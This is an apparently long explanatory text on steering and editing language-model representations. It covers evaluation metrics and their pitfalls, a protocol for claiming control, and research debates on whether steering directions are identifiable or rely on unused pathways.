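Plain addition is the natural first attempt at a broad change of tone or topic. If it changes too much of the rest of the sentence, decoding several candidates and keeping the best is easy to add and made a large difference for LatentOps. Feature gradients are worth the extra computation when the edit is narrow and an SAE is already available. Rescaling takes almost no computation and matters most when an edit averages several codes.

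For one edit to one text, asking a capable language model in plain words is usually simpler and better, and Lee makes the same point about Prism. Moving a code makes more sense when the user wants to adjust an attribute by degrees, apply the same change to thousands of texts, or copy a quality that is easier to show in examples than to describe.

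## Measuring whether the edit worked

The three parts of control success (a changed attribute, preserved content and fluency) each need their own measurement, because an editor can do well on two and fail on the third. Returning the original sentence preserves content and fluency but leaves the attribute unchanged. Replacing every review with "the food is great" produces fluent, positive text but loses the original content. Adding the word "great" five times to a complaint preserves the content and may lead a sentiment classifier to label it positive, but the result isn't fluent.

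### Checking the attribute

Shen and colleagues measured changes of tense with a parser, a program that analyzes grammar. It identified the tense of each edited sentence from the form of its main verb. This method is quick and consistent, but it ignores the rest of the sentence. Their β-VAE (a VAE with a reduced KL weight) turned "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" into "i made up out in the backyard springs salad", which would pass because "made" is in the past tense.

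A sentiment classifier can make a similar mistake by rating a garbled sentence as positive because it contains one strongly positive word. The risk is greater when the same classifier was used to find the direction, as in the earlier example with two axes.

Keyword counts are even easier to game. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes steering language models toward explaining by analogy, with the word "imagine" as one sign of success. Moderate steps raised the keyword count from 0 to 1–3. At a step of 2, one vector raised the count of "imagine" in Gemma's output to 37–40, while quality ratings fell to 1.0–1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

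### BLEU and perplexity

BLEU measures preserved content by comparing the output's wording with the original's:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the original. The factor b is 1 unless the output is shorter than the original, in which case b is less than 1.

One of the reviews in the sentiment experiment was "i really love the authentic food and will come back again". At a step of 1 toward negative sentiment, the denoising autoencoder only inserted "never" before "come back". Counting the full stop as a word, the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the original are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, which gives a BLEU score of 76. At a step of 1.5, the output was "i really do not like the food and will never come back again". This is the better edit because the reviewer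 no longer loves the food, but its BLEU score is only 29.

At a step of 2, the sentence became "i really did not believe the pretentious service and will never go back". It shares no three-word sequence with the original, so its score is 0. This time the low score is deserved, since the review is now about the service. BLEU can't distinguish a necessary change of wording from a loss of content, and it gives a perfect score to an editor that does nothing. (Published scores pool the counts over a whole test set, so one such sentence doesn't bring the total to 0.)

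Perplexity measures fluency with a separate language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

The sum runs over the N words of the text. A perplexity of 32 means the model predicted the words about as well as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely options each time. The value depends on the language model, so perplexities from different papers usually aren't comparable.

Repetitive text can have a very low perplexity, as it did in the latent diffusion experiments. Shen and colleagues therefore also reported reverse perplexity when they tested how well their autoencoders generate new text. They trained a language model on the generated sentences and tested it on real ones, which gives a poor score if the generated sentences lack variety. But neither measure uses the original sentence, so a fluent edit about the wrong subject goes unnoticed.

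### Changing tense

The table compares three of the autoencoders on changing the tense of restaurant reviews. Each edit moved a sentence's code along that autoencoder's mean-difference vector.

| Autoencoder | Tense changed, by the parser | BLEU | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial | 9.7% | 82.2 | 37.4 |
| β-VAE | 49.0% | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| Denoising adversarial | 50.3% | 54.3 | 32.0 |

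The plain model has the best BLEU score because it left most sentences nearly unchanged. The other two models score almost the same on tense, but the denoising model kept more of the original wording and produced more fluent sentences.

Human raters saw 200 of the original sentences, each with an edit from the β-VAE and one from the denoising model in random order. They judged which edits changed the tense and stayed faithful to the original. Two people rated each sentence, and a third rated it if they disagreed. The denoising model alone succeeded on 48 sentences, the β-VAE alone on 25, both on 26 and neither on 67. The raters considered the other 34 unsuitable for a change of tense.

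The denoising model succeeded on 74 of 166 suitable sentences, or 44.6%, and the β-VAE on 51, or 30.7%. The two models were about 1 point apart according to the parser and 14 points apart according to people. Most of that difference probably comes from edits like the one about the backyard salad, which have the right tense but change the sentence's content.

Human ratings depend on what the raters accept as faithful. Shen and colleagues changed "had they informed me of the charge" to "they have informed me of the charge" and present the edit as a success. The original implies that nobody informed the customer, so a strict rater would reject the edit. The denoising model also had clear failures, such as changing "i reported this twice and nothing was done" to "i hate this pizza and nothing done".

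### Changing sentiment

For sentiment, Shen and colleagues tried three step sizes, which reveals the trade-off between changing the attribute and keeping the wording.

| Autoencoder | Step size | Target sentiment, by a classifier | BLEU | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial | 1 | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain adversarial | 1.5 | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Plain adversarial | 2 | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
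| Denoising adversarial | 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Denoising adversarial | 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| Denoising adversarial | 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

Someone who saw only the classifier's results would choose a step of 2. Two of the denoising model's edits show the problems a step of that size can cause.

| Step size | Toward positive | Toward negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "my boyfriend said his pizza was basic and bland also" | "the stew is quite inexpensive and very tasty" |
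| 1 | "my boyfriend said his pizza is also excellent" | "the stew is quite an inexpensive and very large" |
| 1.5 | "my boyfriend and pizza is excellent also" | "the stew is quite a bit overpriced and very fairly brown" |
| 2 | "my smoked pizza is excellent and also exceptional" | "the hostess was quite impossible in an expensive and very few customers" |

A step of 1 already edited the pizza review well, and larger steps only removed the mention of the boyfriend. The stew review did not become clearly negative until 1.5, when its grammar had begun to fail, and at 2 it no longer mentioned the stew. As with the GPT-2 sentence vectors, no single step size works for both reviews.

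The results also show why models should be compared at equal accuracy. At a step of 2, the plain model reached 57.5% accuracy with a BLEU score of 27.4. Interpolating linearly between the denoising model's results at steps of 1 and 1.5 gives a BLEU score of about 28 at the same accuracy. By this rough estimate, denoising hardly improved the trade-off between sentiment and wording, but it did improve fluency, lowering perplexity from 140 to about 48.

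A current language model could make any of these edits from a written instruction, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But the trade-off also affects steering vectors. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that with every steering method they tested, larger steps made the responses less relevant to the instruction.

### Model judges and the harmonic mean

Open-ended responses have no fixed wording to compare with, so researchers usually have another language model rate them. Wu and colleagues ask the judge for three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: how well the response includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

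score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 1 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent response that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

Each response has to be scored separately before the scores are averaged. Suppose one response has ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Both score 0. Averaging each rating across the two responses first gives 1, 1 and 2, which produces a score of 1.2 even though neither response worked.

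A rating of relevance to the instruction is too lenient for editing, because an email can be fully relevant to the request "make this polite" and still contain the wrong delivery date. The second rating should instead measure whether the output preserves the original's facts.

A coherence rating won't catch the wrong date either. One judge prompt in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent. The cutoff for acceptable coherence also varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) requires at least 90% of the coherence of unsteered text, while Subbiah and colleagues mention a usual threshold of 50 out of 100. If unsteered text scores 95, a response that scores 60 meets the 50-point threshold but falls short of the 85.5 that the 90% rule requires.

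Model judges can agree well with people on broad categories. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, three people checked 600 steered responses that a model had labeled as successful, too weakly steered or too strongly steered. Their agreement with the model was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between methods are less certain. *ORBIT* (2026) reports rescoring one set of results with a judge from a different model family. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.78 for the target attributes and 0.86 for coherence. The judges ranked the methods identically when steering combined two or three attributes, but with one attribute they disagreed about which of two methods with close scores was better.

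### Choosing the step size and the baselines

Testing many step sizes and reporting the best result overstates how well steering works. Suppose 14 step sizes are each tested on five prompts, and each succeeds half the time. If the results are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one step size will succeed on all five. Wu and colleagues tried 14 step sizes, but they chose the best one for each concept using five instructions and scored it on five others. Wang and colleagues used the same split.

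The prompts used to build the vector should be separate from the prompts used to test it. Subbiah and colleagues' tests on summaries and emails are therefore better evidence of how their vectors perform on new text than the scores on the original questions.

Too little tuning causes the opposite error, where a concept that can be steered looks as if it can't. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that many studies make this error by testing every concept at one layer and step size. The best layer differed between concepts, and some concepts could be steered only within a narrow range of settings. The same step size can also have very different effects with different methods. In two of the models in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steering with probe weights took steps about 20 times as large as steering with mean differences to get a similar effect.

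Several baselines are needed to show what the vector itself contributed:

- With no edit, the text may already have the attribute. A summary of an academic paper is likely to be formal without steering, so *When is Your LLM Steerable?* leaves out prompts that already succeed at a step of 0. With an autoencoder, a step of 0 also shows how much damage reconstruction does.
- A random direction of the same length shows whether any disturbance would have had the effect. For example, if the goal is fewer insults, a vector that breaks the text may appear to work.
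- A written instruction shows whether steering is worth the trouble. It had the highest average score in AxBench.

Steering can also affect text that should stay the same. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared the increase in the target word's probability with the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Such side effects matter if the vector stays on while the model does other work.

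### Inputs that move the wrong way

Suppose steering raises a model's preference for the wanted answer by 3 on each of two inputs and lowers it by 1.5 on a third. The average effect is +1.5, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on one input in three.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports tests of steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model's preference was the score it gave the wanted answer minus the score it gave the other one. Steering raised this preference on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets, so for some attributes the vector was as likely to lower the preference as to raise it. A lower preference doesn't always change which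 answer the model picks, but it does mean that steering moved the model away from the wanted answer.

Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. The thesis compared seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or examples of the behavior. The resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet they had similar effects on average and tended to work on the same sets of questions, so the problem seems to come more from how the model represents an attribute than from how the prompts are worded.

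Steering open-ended text is also unreliable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* describes 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. As the step size grew, the success rate rose and then fell. Overall, it was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the method. These figures include steps that were far too small or far too large, so tuning could achieve higher rates. The range of step sizes that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

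Edits to surface features such as emojis and capital letters succeeded less often (7% to 15%) than edits to features such as asking a clarifying question (13% to 30%). But Subbiah and colleagues steered emoji use very well in a larger Qwen model, so this ranking may not hold for other models.

### Predicting failure from geometry

Before any steering, several measures can predict which attributes will be difficult to steer. They use the hidden states that produced the vector. Let dᵢ be the difference between the hidden states of the i-th pair of texts, one with the attribute and one without, and let v be the average of these differences.

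Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each dᵢ and v. If it is low, v is a compromise between differences that point in many directions. In the Llama 2 experiments, attributes with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

Separability measures how far apart the two groups are along v, compared with the spread within each group:

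d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

If the group averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviation within each group is 1, d′ is 2. With a standard deviation of 4, d′ is 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily. Steering was more reliable when d′ was higher.

The signal-to-noise ratio uses the spread in every direction instead of only along v. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define it as

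SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance⁺ + total variance⁻)

where the total variance is the sum over all coordinates. In the earlier example with two axes, v is (2, 1) and the total variance in each class is 1.25, so the ratio is 5/2.5 = 2. If the variance of length were 9 instead of 0.25, it would fall to 0.25.

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio was the best predictor of how strongly steering shifted the answers, with a correlation of 0.76. Directional agreement was almost as good a predictor, but the number of dimensions that the differences occupy was a poor one. Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial hidden states in which they knew the true direction of the attribute. In these, a high ratio meant that the mean difference was close to the true direction, which suggests that steering often fails because noisy data give the wrong vector.

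These results are correlations, and all come from multiple-choice questions. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test fluency, so strong steering with a high ratio could still damage the text. They also averaged the steering effect over each dataset, which can hide inputs where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

Robertson and colleagues separate two reasons for low agreement. Prompts with different wording may give different directions for the same question, which better prompts or filtering can often fix. Or the direction may change from question to question, so that no single vector suits them all. They measure this with

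granularity = (average similarity for the same question) / (average similarity for all pairs of differences)

If differences for the same question have an average similarity of 0.8 and all differences average 0.4, granularity is 2. A value near 1 means the direction is about as consistent across questions as within them. Among 20 concepts, higher granularity went with lower steering scores, even after a long search for the best settings. The correlation was −0.46, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

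Researchers disagree somewhat about the main cause of failure. The thesis on Llama 2 argues that adding one vector is too simple a method for many attributes. Robertson and colleagues think that a useful vector usually exists and that finding the right layer and step size is the harder problem. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest directional agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials to get close to the best score, down from 13.7. This supports their view for many concepts, but concepts with high granularity still did worse after the search. Each explanation is probably right for some attributes.

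Besides a predictor based on reading the model's answer from its middle layers, Billa describes a layer's sensitivity as a warning sign, since steering worked worst where tiny random changes to the hidden state had large effects on the output. Part of this relation may reflect depth, because steering was more effective at later layers in these tests.

All of these measures apply to a whole attribute or layer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* describes a classifier that predicts the result for one prompt from the first six tokens of a steered response. The method runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the two sets of hidden states. The classifier uses this comparison to predict whether the full response will be steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. Its average F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was about 0.7 on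 new concepts. It recognized 87% to 93% of the responses that were steered too strongly, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as steered too weakly.

The same classifier can rank step sizes for each prompt. Trying up to 20 of the most promising sizes, and stopping at the first success, worked for nearly as many prompts as trying all of them and generated only 11% as many tokens. But a judge still has to recognize the success, so a fair comparison would allow the same number of attempts with a written instruction and use the same judge.

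### A minimum protocol for claiming control

1. Before testing, specify the model, the layer, the kind of text, the attribute to change and the content that must stay the same.
2. Use separate texts to build the direction, to choose the layer and step size, and to run the final test. With 200 test texts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With five, the margin is more than 40.
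3. Tune each method over its own range of step sizes, with the same number of attempts for every method.
4. Compare the edit with a step of 0, several random directions of the same length and a written instruction.
5. Count a success only when the same output has the new attribute, keeps the content and reads fluently. Don't measure the attribute with the classifier that supplied the direction.
6. Ask people to check a sample of the outputs without telling them which method produced each one.
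7. Report how many inputs succeeded, stayed the same, moved the wrong way, or lost their content or fluency. Give these figures for several step sizes.
8. Repeat the test on a different kind of text before claiming that the direction works there too.

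## Why successful control does not show what a direction means

Suppose a direction passes every step of this protocol. Adding it to the codes of negative reviews produces fluent positive reviews of the same meals, and random directions of the same length don't. These results would not show that the direction is the model's representation of sentiment, i.e. that the model itself uses it to track how positive a text is.

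### The case for the conclusion

An edit is better evidence than a correlation that a direction affects the output. A probe may predict sentiment from numbers that don't affect the decoder's output, but an edit adds a vector to the code and leaves the rest of the computation alone, so any change in the output must come from that vector. The result is also unlikely to be luck, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one. A random guess would therefore rarely come close to a direction that changes sentiment and little else.

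Lee similarly argues that the precision of the edits in Prism suggests its SAE features represent specific units of meaning, rather than just correlations or rough clusters. One feature, labeled "Written in French language", turned an English passage into broken but recognizable French, although the training text was mostly filtered for English. Adding three features at once, for historical commentary, baking and nautical terms, produced a sentence about Atlantic shipwrecks, cake decorations and sailing. Directions that worked only by accident would probably not combine so well.

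Lee picked these examples by hand and calls the evidence only suggestive, but it does show that the decoder responds to the directions. Saying that a direction represents a concept also implies that no other direction would work as well, and that the model uses this one when it processes ordinary text. Finding a vector that controls the output is weak evidence for either claim, because a search can also find a vector that makes a language model write 28 random tokens, which correspond to no concept.

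### Rotating a latent space

Imagine a VAE whose codes have two coordinates, the first for sentiment and the second for length. Now rotate every code by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

If the decoder gets an extra first step that undoes the rotation, the new model gives every sentence the same probability as the old one. The prior stays the same too, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin. The code (3, 4), for instance, becomes about (4.95, 0.71), and both are 5 units from the origin. Yet each new coordinate mixes sentiment and length, and the likelihood gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates.

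The encoder describes each cloud of codes with a separate standard deviation for each coordinate, so it can stretch a cloud along an axis but not at an angle. The training objective, unlike the likelihood, may therefore favor the axes that best fit the shapes of the clouds. These axes could happen to match sentiment and length, but nothing guarantees it. Xu and colleagues did find a coordinate that predicted sentiment in their VAE, but they needed sentiment labels to identify it.

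In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result, which covers every prior with independent coordinates, including priors that a rotation would change, such as a uniform distribution over a cube. A representation is disentangled when each factor behind the data, such as sentiment or length, affects only one coordinate. For each of these priors, the coordinates can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old one but the distribution of codes stays the same. The original and remixed models produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so no one can tell from the texts alone which model has the meaningful coordinates.

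Rotation matters less for a mean-difference vector than for a single coordinate. In the example, the sentiment direction (1, 0) becomes about (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation, and adding it has the same effect as before. Someone with sentiment labels would find it in either space. Rotation only undermines the claim that a particular coordinate, or a direction chosen without labels, means something. But the theorem also allows nonlinear transformations, which can turn a straight line into a curve. Sentiment could then be a direction in one model but not in another, even if both models give every text the same probability.

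Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to produce disentangled codes. The method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, or 59% when combined with the strength of its penalty. The rest came from the random seed, which sets the arbitrary start of training. They found no reliable way to recognize a good run without labels. The images showed simple shapes, toys and cars, so the percentages may differ for text.

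Extra assumptions can make the coordinates unique. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, and the data are linear mixtures of them, independent component analysis recovers the factors up to order and scale. For more complicated mixtures, knowing which examples share a factor or in what order the examples occurred can help.

Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder learns from the hidden states of pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it recovers the concepts that changed, again up to order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. An ordinary SAE has no such guarantee. Its sparsity penalty rules out most ways of remixing the features, but several lists of features may still fit the same hidden states about equally well.

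### Different vectors with the same effect

Labels can locate the average difference between positive and negative texts, but a different vector might steer just as well. For a small step, a language model's output scores change by approximately αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each score responds to each number in the hidden state. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

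J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector makes no difference to the output. The set of all such vectors is the null space of J.

Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates, and there are two output scores, which respond only to the first two:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The vectors v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 3) both raise the first score by 1 and leave the second unchanged, although the angle between them is about 72 degrees. Used as probes, they would give very different results. The amount of v in a hidden state h is h₁, while the amount of v′ is proportional to h₁ + 3h₃. If the first coordinate tracks sentiment and the third tracks length, the texts with the most v′ are mainly long ones. Steering with either vector has the same effect on the scores, so that effect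 can't show which vector deserves the label "sentiment".

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this ambiguity affects steering vectors in general. They tested this claim in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including sentiment. For each trait, they computed a mean-difference vector v at a middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. They then drew random unit vectors perpendicular to v and, on 100 new prompts, compared steering with v to steering with v plus one of these vectors.

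Classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. Cohen's d measures the difference between the two kinds of steering by dividing the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath treated the two kinds as equivalent when d was below 0.2. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. For sentiment, it was 0.10 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen.

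### How strong the evidence is

The proof needs a vector v₀ that has no effect on the output, and there may not be one. A language model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its hidden state, so J has enough rows for every direction to affect the output. J also varies with the prompt, and v₀ would have to leave the output unchanged for every prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked one layer of GPT-2 Small and found that every direction in its hidden state affects at least one later component. This is evidence against an exact null space, though only from one layer of one small model.

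It is more plausible that the output responds weakly to many directions than that it is completely unaffected by them. In that case, the size of the added vector matters. If the first score in the example had a weight of 0.01 on the third coordinate instead of 0, adding 3 to that coordinate would change the score by only 0.03. Adding 300 would change it by 3, three times the effect of v.

Whether two vectors are equivalent also depends on the inputs, which is why *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a null space relative to a particular set of inputs. Two vectors might have the same effect on restaurant reviews but different effects on emails, so testing on more kinds of text can narrow down the candidates.

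Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the hidden states instead of from J. They recorded states for 200 prompts, counted the dimensions along which the states varied noticeably, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. In Llama, they counted 57 to 63 such dimensions out of 4,096. But if each prompt supplies one hidden state, 200 prompts can't vary along more than 199 dimensions. The method would therefore assign at least 95% of Llama's dimensions to the null space whatever the model did with them. (The published shares, such as 94.3% for a count of 57, seem to come from dividing by 1,000. Dividing by 4,096 gives 98.6%.)

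Even with more prompts, low variation would be weak evidence that a direction has no effect. A train's emergency brake rarely moves, but pulling it has a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones J ignores.

The main test is also hard to interpret because the length of v is not given. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10. Similar results would not be surprising after such a small turn.

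In a more demanding test, described in an appendix, the perpendicular vector was as long as v. For sentiment in Qwen, steering with v moved the next-token scores by a distance of 67.6, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 62.8. A vector in the null space would not have moved them. In Llama, the distances were 87.7 and 61.8.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further than adding a perpendicular one did. This is expected from the geometry, because replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector of equal length shifts the hidden state √2 times as far as adding one. If the output responded equally to every direction, adding would move the scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as far as replacing. In Qwen, this ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 for all five traits.

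They suggest that a perpendicular vector changes many token scores in unrelated ways that don't add up to a change in the trait. This seems plausible but is weaker than their definition of equivalence, which requires identical outputs. The altered vectors also all contain v in full, so the test would give the same result if the model had exactly one sentiment direction and everything perpendicular to it were irrelevant to sentiment.

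A second comparison avoids this problem by using the first principal component of the hidden states, a vector obtained by another method. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet d was only 0.19. Across all ten combinations of trait and model, d stayed below 0.27.

Weak steering could explain this. A principal component has no natural sign, so the method could equally have returned a vector pointing the opposite way, which should have the opposite effect. If the vectors had strong effects, their signs must have matched by chance all ten times, unless someone chose them to match. The results would be similar whatever the signs if neither vector changed the scores much. The tables don't report how much v changed the traits compared with no steering, which would help test this explanation.

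A small d does not establish equivalence either. If the two sets of 100 scores are independent, chance gives d an average size of about 0.11 when there is no real difference. The averages of 0.12 and 0.13 are therefore consistent with no difference, but the margin of error for one comparison is about 0.28, which is wider than the threshold of 0.2. Showing that a difference is below 0.2 would usually take more than 400 prompts per group. The threshold should also depend on the effect of v, because a difference of 0.2 is large if v has an effect of only 0.3.

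Some other results exceed the threshold. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average size of d for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen, which suggests some perpendicular vectors did change sentiment. In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar kinds of prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variation in the classifier's scores, but more variation would normally make d smaller, because the standard deviation is the denominator of d.

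The experiments therefore add little to the mathematical argument, but a narrower version of it holds up well. Someone who judges an edit by a sentiment score has one number per prompt, not a score for every token in the vocabulary. For small steps, 100 prompts then put at most 100 constraints on a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the vector could change along at least 3,996 dimensions without affecting any of the measured scores. Comparing the full outputs might distinguish some of the vectors that produce the same sentiment scores.

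### Control through an unused pathway

A direction can also control the output through a part of the network that ordinary text never activates. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network. Let its input x be the sentiment of a review, from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. The network copies x into two of its three hidden units and computes

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

For an ordinary input, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), so the output is x. The first unit tracks sentiment but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would strongly affect the output. Only the third passes sentiment on to the output.

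Activation patching measures the amount of a direction in one text's hidden state and copies it into another's. Suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't include the third unit. A negative review has the hidden state (−1, 0, −1), and a positive review has (1, 0, 1). Copying the positive review's amount into the negative review adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (0, 1, −1). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it becomes 2·1 − 1 = 1. This is the same output as for a positive review, even though the third unit still has its value from the negative review.

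Patching either of the first two units alone would do nothing. The first differs between the reviews but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but is the same in both reviews. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second.

Steering adds a chosen vector, so it could use the second unit directly, depending on where the vector comes from. The mean difference between positive and negative reviews is (2, 0, 2), which does not change the second unit. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output would find (0, 2, 1), which relies mostly on the second unit. In this network, at least, a vector taken from ordinary texts is safer than one optimized for its effect.

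Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found two directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. One was inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other was in the residual stream, the hidden state that every layer reads from and adds to.

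The block has 3,072 neurons, and the next weight matrix reduces them to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on later computation, whatever the prompt. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
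| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

As in the tiny network, most of the effect in the feed-forward block depended on the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Replacing all the block's activity slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the part ignored by the three most relevant attention heads was removed. (The test used those heads because there is no part of the residual stream that every later component ignores.) Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the direction's success doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

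### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling such directions illusions. It points out that hidden states naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually include some of this variation. The tiny network supports this point, because its mean-difference vector (2, 0, 2) includes the ignored first unit.

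Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject the third unit, which everyone agrees is faithful. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a patch along this vector has only 20% of the original effect. But they leave the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45, while patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. They expect rescaling to make the result worse, but it restores the full effect. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the corrected test, because removing its ignored part leaves a vector along the same line. The tiny network has only one output, so it can't show whether the test is good.

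Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The direction in the feed-forward block weakened the model's preference for the correct name but made it choose the wrong one only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They regard this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, and that three components with this effect would together change the answer. Still, a direction that changes so few answers is a weak example of successful control.

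In a further experiment on factual questions, patching could make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared without the ignored part of the direction. But Wu and colleagues note that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer.

The disagreement is partly about words. Wu and colleagues would treat a dormant pathway as an interesting discovery about what the network can do. But a claim about how the model represents sentiment is about what the network does with ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues concede that this distinction is artificial in the tiny network, where rotating the hidden units could make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. The distinction is easier to defend in a real transformer, where the same rotation would have to mix the neurons of one block with the residual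 stream, which is a separate part of the computation.

### How often edits use unused pathways

Grant and colleagues found that common interventions, including mean-difference vectors and SAE reconstructions, produce hidden states unlike those from ordinary text. This difference can be harmless, as when a vector changes only the first unit of the tiny network. It can also activate an unused pathway or cause behavior changes that appear only on other inputs.

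Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem measurable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" in one task and between "he" and "she" in the other. The hidden pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they did not affect normal answers. Switching them off after a successful intervention showed whether the success had depended on them.

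Checking whether the altered hidden state looked normal did not reveal which successes used a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal states identified these successes less accurately than guessing in every model, because interventions that used a planted pathway tended to stay closer to normal states. Trained directions often used the pathways. When Liu and Chen trained directions on models with the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways.

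The planted pathways show that this can happen but don't show how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being active outside their usual range. In one Qwen2.5-7B setting, where the search had to avoid the main directions the model normally uses, the figure was about 30%. The true shares could be higher because the check misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. The tasks also involve a single word, and edits to whole sentences might behave differently.

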